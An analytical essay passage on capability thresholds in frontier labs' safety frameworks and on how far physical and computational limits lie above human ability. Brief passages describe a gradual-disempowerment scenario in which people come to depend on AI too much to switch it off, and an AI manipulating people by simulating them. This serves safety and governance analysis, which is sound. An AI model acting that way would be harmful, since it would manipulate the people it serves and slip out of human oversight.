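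Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, they cover biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and, unlike OpenAI's list, the use of AI to manipulate people on a large scale. One of the AI research levels applies when a model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. Applying this level requires comparing the model with particular teams, but not estimating the whole company's pace.

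### Counting computation

The amount of computation used in training is the easiest criterion to apply because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before starting it. Hacking skill, by contrast, can't be tested until the model exists. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

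Hendrycks and colleagues call compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between a model's compute and its scores on standard benchmarks. Chips are also physical, so governments can count them and stop smugglers, which is much harder with ideas.

A correlation with general scores doesn't show where any particular danger begins, though, and the relationship moves as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a third of the computation each year. Two years later, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs

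10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25,

which is far below California's line, although the model is just as capable. METR's findings at Anthropic point the same way, since METR was confident that the recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. A legislature could lower the number every year, but it would then catch more and more models that nobody worries about. Compute seems more useful for choosing which models to test than for deciding which ones are dangerous.

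### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre objects that "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He wants to restrict the combination of autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how good it is at them). Full AGI in his sense has all three at or above the level of top humans. A chess engine is highly intelligent but has almost no generality, while a chatbot that answers one question at a time is very general but has little autonomy.

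He thinks the combination makes people so effective and would let machines replace them altogether. He would hold developers who build all three into one system strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Developers who left one property out could qualify for protection from that liability. He would also put hard caps on the computation used to train AI and to run it. He would cap both because limiting the computation used to run a system also limits how fast it can think.

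A program that could only design viruses would have one of the three abilities on Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's list, but its very low generality would put it outside Aguirre's main zone. He also proposes lighter rules for less general systems, which might cover it. By contrast, an autonomous office assistant as good as the best professionals would fall inside the main zone even if it knew no virology and couldn't hack anything.

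Autonomy is also easy to add. A user can connect a chatbot to a small program that feeds each answer back in as the next instruction, and leave it running for days. Liability would therefore have to depend on what a model can do once someone gives it tools, however the developer marketed it. OpenAI already defines its Critical cyber threshold by what a model equipped with tools can do.

None of these marks depends on where the limits of intelligence are. A model crosses OpenAI's cyber threshold if it can find working attacks on many hardened systems, even if it misses most of their flaws. Anthropic's research threshold compares the pace of two periods, and a compute threshold is a number. Aguirre mentions limits only to say that human intelligence is "by no means" one, and his mark starts at the level of top humans. The thresholds hardly involve superintelligence either. OpenAI's closest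 reference is to a "superhuman" research scientist, in a single field. The exception is the disempowerment test in the summary of the Sanders–Casar bill.

### Rules written by the companies they bind

A threshold in a company's own policy protects the public only if the company keeps to it when that becomes difficult. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one, but that didn't happen. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, the company announced that it needed to go beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI later rated both Astra and Terra by the 2025 text.

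Taken literally, that text required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August the company held back its largest training run but continued smaller runs and evaluations, partly to test whether its safeguards worked. This is a sensible way to design safeguards, and OpenAI might have learned less by stopping everything. But the continued work went beyond what the rule allowed, unless OpenAI had already settled on the Critical standard by then.

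The framework also covers the case where a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges doing so and if it remains more protective than the competitor. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only requires OpenAI to be slightly more protective than the least careful company in the market.

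Anthropic went further and changed what happens when a model reaches one of its thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026, saying the new version would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The edition in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports with outside review.

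The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has charged that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. But a different chief executive could choose not to do these things, and a commitment was supposed to remove that freedom. When Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, this didn't oblige it to stop anything, as the 2023 pledge might have. McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety measures.

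The company also decides who applies the thresholds. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Defenders of the thresholds have a fair answer to some of this. Voluntary frameworks were the model for legislation, and GovAI names California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as laws that build on them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. Outside checks have also become more serious. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks legal trouble that a blog post doesn't bring. Revising a threshold isn't always a retreat, because a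 firm that couldn't amend one written in 2023 would be stuck with whatever it had failed to foresee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model can move to each new stage, and the company was then still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These answers work best for companies in countries with such laws. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would stop at a danger threshold, because armed forces want the hacking ability that the threshold is meant to flag. Without a way to verify a pause, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead rely on rival powers threatening to sabotage each other, and on keeping advanced chips away from terrorists.

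### Dangers left off the list

A list of dangers can also leave something out. OpenAI's first framework had thresholds for persuasion, and a model was Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needs a response from society. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society must respond but thinks this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking the danger. He put the argument to OpenAI's own model o3 and got back a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research topic.

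OpenAI's other selection rules narrow the list further. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Slow harms don't easily meet that last condition. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one in which companies hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, people lose the skills to take over again, and eventually people depend on the systems too much to switch them off. No single step looks dangerous or requires a hacker, a virologist or an automated researcher, so testing for the three abilities on their own list wouldn't detect it.

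They could reply that this danger comes from how widely people adopt AI, so testing a model is the wrong tool, and laws on the duties of AI agents would do more. That seems right, but it also means that a government that monitored only the named abilities would miss part of the problem.

A threshold can also be set at the wrong level even when the list includes the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 framework, found the High level for cybersecurity vague and noted that it depends on automation. Hackers with AI help could become far more effective well before any model ran whole operations alone. The commentary also considered the Critical level extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level.

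The best defence of a short list is that including automated AI research can help cover dangers nobody has thought of. If unforeseen abilities mostly arrive through a burst of faster research, watching the pace of research will give warning before they appear. This is a strong reason to keep automated AI research on every list, and METR's work shows that outsiders can measure it, at least roughly. But new dangers can also come from ordinary progress or from many agents working together. A model could reach OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion without any acceleration in research.

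## How far the physical limits lie above human ability

A company can apply a capability threshold for hacking or virology without knowing where the limits of intelligence lie. But the choice between a human-relative and a limit-based definition of superintelligence depends heavily on those limits, because the definitions differ only if the limits lie well above what the best human groups can do.

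Physics gives some firm numerical limits on computing. Drawing conclusions about ability from them takes further steps, and the evidence for those steps is much weaker.

### Heat, mass, space and light

Whenever a computer erases a bit of information, it gives off at least a minimum amount of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, therefore pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. The limit covers only operations that lose information. Adding 3 and 5 and keeping only the 8 loses information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. A "reversible" computer would keep enough to run every step backwards, so it could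 in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Bremermann's limit comes from quantum mechanics, which doesn't let a system with energy E change its state more than about E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. If all of a computer's mass m counts as energy, by Einstein's E = mc², the maximum is mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

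I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. A sphere with the mass and size of a human brain could hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Bostrom's 1998 figures give the brain 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so even at a thousand bits per synapse it holds more than 24 orders of magnitude less than the bound allows. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten.

Neither of these bounds is much use to an engineer. A computer running at Bremermann's limit would use all its mass as energy and would resemble a nuclear explosion more than a machine.

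The speed of light becomes a constraint much sooner. Light travels only 15 centimetres during one cycle of a two-gigahertz processor, so the parts of a warehouse-sized computer can't all work in step. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth. A machine that thinks very fast has to be compact, or its parts will spend much of their time waiting for one another.

### Six and a half orders of magnitude in the chips

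Landauer's limit gives the most useful estimate of how much better chips could get, because the supply of energy already restricts how many chips a company can run. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, works it out as follows:

1. A joule pays for about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures.
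2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 8 bits. With a little extra for intermediate steps, call it 10.
3. The best possible chip therefore does 3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
4. Today's chips do about 10¹³, so there is room for a 3,000,000-fold improvement, or about 6.5 OOMs.

The answer doesn't depend much on the second step. If each operation had to erase 40 bits instead of 10, 5.9 orders of magnitude of room would still remain.

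It is more doubtful that a real chip could get near the limit. Random heat would corrupt a bit stored with so little energy. Ordinary switches need a larger energy barrier to be reliable, and they lose that energy every time they switch, so a conventional chip would probably stop one or two OOMs short. Forethought also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the current way of making chips has room for about a 200-fold improvement, or 2.3 OOMs. The other four OOMs would need a technology that nobody has yet.

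A definition of superintelligence needs to compare the physical limits with people rather than with today's chips. A brain uses about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations from each joule. That is about five times as many as today's chips get, and Landauer's limit is 5.8 orders of magnitude above the brain's figure. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. The lowest value in Bostrom's 1998 range would make the gap 6.8 orders of magnitude, and the highest would make it 3.8. Even 3.8 orders of magnitude is a factor of several thousand, so people are far below the limit on computing per unit of energy.

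### Sunlight, software and the totals

Better chips are one of three sources of effective compute in Forethought's estimate. The others are more chips and better software.

The number of chips depends on how much energy is available to run them. In early 2025 AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would give a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

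Forethought's central estimate for software is 12 OOMs. Its totals depend on which sources AI manages to improve:

| Source of improvement | Room (OOMs) | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy, instead of Earth's share | 14 | 32 |

Rounding alone removes about one OOM, since 6.5 became 6 and a factor of 300,000, which is about 5.5 OOMs, became 5. But much larger errors are possible. Forethought calls the work a "rough research note", expresses less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions, and leaves out regulation and rising costs, which could slow progress long before physical limits do.

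Some of the figures are also much more certain than others. Astronomers know the Sun's output accurately, and Landauer's limit is well-tested physics. The software figure rests on guesses about how people learn, and it makes up more than half of the 23 OOMs.

Recent growth in compute shows how far away these limits are in practice. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, 23 OOMs would take 23 years, but investment would have to grow more than a billionfold, which no economy could pay for unless AI had already transformed it.

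### Where the software ceiling comes from

No law of physics gives a limit on how good software can get on a given computer, so Forethought uses human learning as a benchmark. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, thirty years of learning (about 10⁹ seconds) takes about 10²⁴ operations. In March 2025, Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹. If an operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, people would learn with 100,000 times less computation.

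Human learning isn't the best possible either. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, list ways to beat it and guess how much each would be worth:

| Improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of time on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
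| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of what varies between people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Faster communication between minds | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Multiplying the high ends gives 9 × 10¹³, or 14 OOMs, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10 because some items probably overlap. They add these 4 to 10 OOMs to the 5 between GPT-6 and a person, which gives a range of 9 to 15, and take the midpoint, 12.

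The top row has the widest range. AI developers have found that a model learns most efficiently with roughly 20 pieces of data per adjustable parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses and takes in about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, at one a second, which is far less than this rule calls for. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule. If more data gave only a factor of 10, the high end of the table would fall from 14 OOMs to 10 before any allowance for overlap.

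They also doubt the estimate because the largest improvement they found in the historical record was much smaller, about 2 orders of magnitude over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. A ceiling 12 orders of magnitude up is far beyond that. The estimate covers how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute. It doesn't mean that a developer could train today's systems with a trillionth of the compute.

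Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far software could improve starting instead from the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They expect that AI to learn 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person, which puts the software ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above it.

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, assumes faster progress. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, AI in that scenario gains about 6 OOMs of effective compute in eight months and becomes a superintelligent AI researcher. It gains another 4 OOMs in the next five months and becomes superintelligent at everything. The calculation behind the scenario assumed no growth in computing power, so software would have to supply all 10 OOMs.

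That is possible if the ceiling is 16 OOMs up. If it is only 6 OOMs up, software improvements run out just as the system becomes a superintelligent researcher, and on that hardware the human-relative and limit-based definitions almost coincide for AI research. Davidson and Houlden treat every ceiling between 6 and 16 OOMs as equally likely, which implies a 40% chance that software alone wouldn't get to general superintelligence. More or better chips could still get there.

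The forecasters now expect slower progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes growth in computing power and focuses on AI's research taste. The forecasters object that Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers, which they consider a much less natural unit. If only research taste improves, their median estimate is that each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take more than 15 years. In 38% of their simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

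In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress can also slow well before the ceiling. The pace depends on r, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows once it falls below. Their median starting value is 1.2, and they assume that r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, so it reaches 1 a sixth of the way there. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude up, progress would start to slow after about 2. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that software improvements alone could sustain an explosion for more than one order of magnitude.

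The two groups differ mainly over how quickly software could approach its limit, and neither has measured where that limit is. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to it a "massive remaining uncertainty". It is reasonable to believe that human learning leaves room for several orders of magnitude of improvement, because the listed handicaps are real, but I would put little weight on the figure of 12.

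### Thinking ten thousand times faster

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question of software efficiency by arguing from speed. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from the same gap between transistors and neurons as Bostrom, but put a neuron's top firing rate at about 100 times a second. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. Then, at a billion operations a second,

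10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000,

so the machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. It would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares intend their figure of 1,000 to be generous. They assume that hundreds of transistors represent each neuron's state, and that this state has to change 1,000 times in series during each spike. That would be enough if the strength of a spike depended on 999 separate interactions along its path, each affecting the next. They reject the simplest model, in which each neuron is either firing or silent and fixed circuits work out which neurons fire next, because real spikes vary in strength and shape and a machine with fixed circuits couldn't learn.

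The 1,000 operations cover passing a spike along, but not the computation that decides whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computation that takes, but they would be surprised if it needed many more than 1,000 steps in a row, because biology tends to do things in parallel. Even if each spike took 100,000 steps in a row, the machine would still think 100 times faster than a person.

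Energy doesn't seem to be an obstacle either. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a mind running 10,000 times faster needs 10¹⁹, which would take about a megawatt with today's chips. Companies are building data centres that will use a thousand times as much power.

The harder problem is moving data. The argument is about how fast transistors switch, and a machine that reached this speed might need specially designed circuits. Ordinary AI chips keep much of their data in separate memory, and Genewein and colleagues warn that moving it between memory and processors, or between chips, can take up most of the time as models grow. Communication over long distances would also seem slower. A signal takes 67 milliseconds to get halfway around the Earth, which would feel like 11 minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours.

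The argument makes a strong case that human thought is far slower than physics allows. It assumes that software already exists that thinks as well as a person, and it leaves open how much better than ours a machine's thoughts could be. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect machines to think better, but the calculation doesn't depend on that.

### What more computing buys

If effective compute can grow by 12 orders of magnitude, Genewein and colleagues describe two ways this could translate into ability. Ability might grow in proportion to effective compute, in which case a tenfold increase in effective compute each year would make ability grow exponentially too. Or each equal step in ability might need ten times as much effective compute as the last, in which case 12 orders of magnitude would allow just 12 steps.

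The evidence on AI models suggests something closer to diminishing returns. Their performance has improved with scale along fairly predictable power laws. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of a model's errors. After a trillionfold increase, or 12 tenfold increases, the model would still make 0.8¹² ≈ 7% of its original errors. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the increase in compute might suggest. Genewein and colleagues add that giving today's models more computing time to think about a problem improves their answers, but that the gains level off fairly quickly.

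Even so, a small gain on a scale of errors might be large compared with the differences between people. Davidson and Houlden use a conversion from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute would allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. He equates the gain in capability with an improvement of 8 orders of magnitude in a person's rank within a profession. If the median researcher at a leading AI company is the 1,000th best in the world, the best is 3 orders of magnitude ahead in rank, so the AI's gain is about 2.7 times that gap.

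On this conversion, 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute would give more than the twofold lead the AI Futures Project requires, at least in AI research. But nobody has tested the conversion above the human level. Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. They recognise that this could be too optimistic if developers have to use a lot of compute to make good training data.

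Extra compute barely helps with some problems. If each additional item in a planning problem doubles the work needed to find the best plan, 12 orders of magnitude more compute would let a machine handle only 40 more items, because 2⁴⁰ is about 10¹². All 32 orders of magnitude, with the energy of the entire Sun, would add 106 items.

An approximate plan is usually good enough, though, so sceptics would need to find important problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Genewein and colleagues report that theorists know much less about these. For many problems, finding and running an approximation that needs little compute may be the only way to learn how good one can be.

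### Running out of things to learn from

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues the opposite of Forethought's view. The writer expects the limits to take hold when AI reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", because computing power, algorithms, data and scientific experiments will all run short.

The post's argument about computing power is outdated. It relies on forecasts that Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would end by around 2025, whereas Genewein and colleagues' 2026 report still uses an improvement of 1.5-fold a year. The author also conceded in the comments that the argument about algorithms was the weakest.

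The argument about data is better. If AI needs exponentially more data for each equal improvement, and developers have already used a tenth of all books and web pages, using the rest would increase the data only tenfold. A person with an IQ of 150 who grew up in a rainforest would become very good at identifying plants, but wouldn't discover quantum physics.

A commenter replied that a better method is possible, since people learn from far less data than AI models do. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person takes in about a billion pieces of data by the age of thirty. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens (fragments of words), 3,000 times as many. The post's author answered that evolution may have already brought the brain close to what it needs to be, so that a child only fine-tunes it.

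Davidson and Houlden estimate that the human genome holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is far too little to contain a library of facts about the world. Evolution could still have supplied a very good way of learning, because a program can be short and yet extremely hard to find. The human example therefore shows that learning from little data is possible, but not that AI developers will soon work out how to do it.

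Developers can also make data. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to stop improving or get worse. In chess and Go, however, DeepMind's AlphaZero improved far beyond human level by playing against itself, because the rules showed which side had won. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, so progress there may not depend on human writing for long. It is much harder to simulate a new drug's effect on a patient or a voter's reaction to a policy, because a simulation contains only what its designers already know. (For some systems, such as the weather, better data would help only up to a point.)

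### Waiting for experiments

Thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five spent thinking and five waiting for results from patients. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about four and a half hours, but the project would still take five years. A more capable AI might choose better experiments and need fewer of them, or run many at once, but neither would shorten an experiment that has to follow each patient for five years.

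AI research has shorter experiments, and even there extra thinking is worth much less than it might seem. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 copies of an equally capable AI, each thinking 30 times faster, so that the total amount of thinking grows 900-fold. The supply of computers for experiments stays the same. In their simple economic model, the extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5:

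2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15.

A 900-fold increase in thinking makes software improve only about 15 times faster, and the simulations use a median of 8 to be cautious. These numbers depend on a guess that thinking and computing for experiments matter equally, but it is hard to avoid the general conclusion that software progress speeds up much less than thinking increases.

Research also gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite a study in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and others estimated that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. That is a severe obstacle when the researchers are human, because each one takes years to train. If AI systems could do the work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would provide 18 times as many of them in about fifteen months.

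### If each mind stops near the human level

The sceptical post concludes that AI probably has an upper limit at "a very very intelligent human being" who remembers everything people know. Even if that is right, AI could still meet the human-relative definitions, because developers could run many copies. Twenty thousand copies of the sceptic's AI, each thinking ten times faster than a person, would do 200,000 person-years of work in one year, as much as 20,000 experts in Google DeepMind's definition do in ten years. By that count they would come close to meeting the definition, though no copy would be smarter than the smartest human.

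For this reason, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems. I think this is the strongest argument that human-relative superintelligence doesn't require a system near the limits. It holds even if AI closes only a modest part of the gap between human ability and the physical limits estimated above, and it doesn't depend on how clever a single mind can be.

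Its weakness is that it counts person-years as if copies were as varied as the experts they replace. Twenty thousand copies of one model know the same things and may all miss the same idea. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as developers use now, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. People took centuries to develop those concepts and needed telescopes and experiments as well as thought. If today's models lack ideas of that kind, more copies would help only if some could make new observations.

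## Tasks that leave little room above human performance

More computing power can't improve performance on a task that people already do perfectly, and it adds little on a task that nobody can do well. If most tasks were of these two kinds, a system could reach the limits of intelligence and still not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires greatly exceeding people in nearly every domain.

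Chess leaves plenty of room above the best human score, but other tasks leave little, for two different reasons. On an easy task, people score far above guessing and the best of them come close to the highest possible score. On an intractable task, the highest possible score is itself close to what guessing earns, so the best human and the best possible machine both do little better than guess. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, gives noughts and crosses as an easy game and pinball as an intractable one, because nobody can plan a pinball shot through more than a few bounces.

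### Why better measurements buy so little time

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory to argue that some tasks have a low ceiling on performance. A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially over time. Every instrument has finite precision, so forecasts of a chaotic system eventually fail. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the world's whole future, but he assumed it knew the world's exact state.

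The main example is weather forecasting. Computer forecasts are good for a few days ahead and have improved steadily, but beyond about ten days they are worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

A simple model shows why a cleverer forecaster can't do much about this. Suppose that errors double every day, that thermometers are accurate to 0.01 degrees, and that a forecast becomes useless once it is 10 degrees out. The error after t days is 0.01 × 2^t, so the forecast lasts

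t = log₂(10 / 0.01) = log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 days.

With thermometers a thousand times more accurate, it lasts

t = log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 days.

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by about ten days, so a 100-day forecast would need thermometers about 10²⁷ times as accurate as the original ones. A superintelligence could build a better model of the atmosphere and choose better places to measure, but it couldn't work out digits that no instrument recorded.

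In pinball, physics sets a limit on the measurements too. Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a tiny distance d, it hits the next disk at an angle that differs by at least d/2 (with d in centimetres). The rebound doubles this difference, and over the next 5 cm the two paths move at least 5d apart. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes

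10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² ≈ 0.024 metres

after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Heninger takes an atom's width as the finest precision possible and concludes that no intelligence could predict the path beyond about 12 bounces. That is too strict, because quantum mechanics allows much finer precision for something as heavy as a pinball. But each extra bounce needs another fivefold gain in precision, so even at the quantum limit the forecast would fail after roughly 20 bounces.

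The calculation shows that a ceiling exists, but not that people are close to it. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with better cameras might still beat us at predicting eight bounces ahead. Some features of chaotic systems are also predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but the average July rainfall is easy to estimate, and a superintelligence might be better than we are at finding such regularities. In more complicated chaotic systems, even the averages can change unpredictably.

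### Whether people are like the weather

Heninger and Johnson tentatively extend the argument to human behaviour. They reason that a superintelligence will find a person harder to manipulate if it can't predict how that person will respond to what it says.

The evidence that brains are chaotic is mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers flashed a light at a retina. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded the same way to every flash. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above twelve only every fourth. Above fifteen, it became chaotic. Single neurons can also behave chaotically, but chaos is hard to tell from random noise in recordings of whole brains. AI Impacts calls the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in general "clearly false", since we can predict some of it long in advance.

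Where a brain is chaotic, errors grow so quickly that even the most accurate possible copy would diverge from the original within about a second. This would stop an AI from manipulating someone by simulating them, trying thousands of arguments on the copy and using the one that works. AI Impacts thinks the limit on persuading people may be fairly low, though it hadn't compared this guess with the most effective brainwashing that people have managed.

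However, persuasion doesn't require predicting anyone's exact thoughts. A good salesperson can't predict a customer's next thought, but knows which offers usually work. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post similarly argued that people already manipulate one another easily. The argument from chaos is therefore much stronger against precise, long-term control of a particular person than against influence that works on average.

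### Steering without seeing far ahead

Pinball experts catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. The ball rarely enters the chaotic part of the table, so they don't need to predict a dozen bounces. A reviewer of Heninger's article *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* quoted the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. Heninger acknowledged the strategy and took it as evidence that players do best by avoiding chaos. But if they can avoid it, a low limit on how well anyone can predict the ball doesn't imply a low limit on the score.

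Frequent correction also makes long forecasts unnecessary. Suppose errors double each day, as in the weather example, but a controller can measure the system every day to within 0.01 and push it back into place. The error never grows beyond 0.02, so the controller needs only a one-day forecast. Tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor, depend on this. The plasma inside is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds without control, but fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place. One of Heninger's critics concluded that fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can partly replace one another.

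The same critic pointed out that besides forecasting hurricanes, a government can change taxes and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on the coast, a plan that works whichever day a storm arrives.

Control is also limited, because the controller has to keep acting faster than errors grow. AI Impacts thinks this would be impossible for a whole brain if the important disturbances start among its atoms. Other people can also resist. Skill can't overcome every disadvantage, since even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who began with enough extra stones. But chaos limits people as well, so a machine competing with them doesn't need to overcome these physical limits.

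Steven Byrnes imagines an AI with the abilities of 10 trillion capable people working at 100 times human speed. Such an AI would vastly outperform us at coping with weather without being omniscient. It could redesign the crops, houses and flood defences that weather affects, even though it would be no better than us at forecasting a particular day's weather three months ahead.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a more general argument for low ceilings. They think intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less for long-term ones, where everyone relies on rules of thumb. Their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might have little advantage over a human executive with AI advisers.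 But the data would look the same if companies accepted somewhat less intelligence in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts also objects that finding the best rules of thumb is itself difficult. It accepts that an AI's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

### What human experts can tell us

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016 preprint, later published in *Physica Scripta*), Kaj Sotala studied the same question by looking at human expertise. He started from the objection that forecasting further ahead takes exponentially more computing and data, so extra intelligence soon stops helping.

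Sotala found that people become experts only where events follow stable patterns and feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts don't. An analyst may never learn whether a judgment was right, and so can't improve. People may therefore perform poorly at a task because they had no good way to learn it, even if much better performance is possible.

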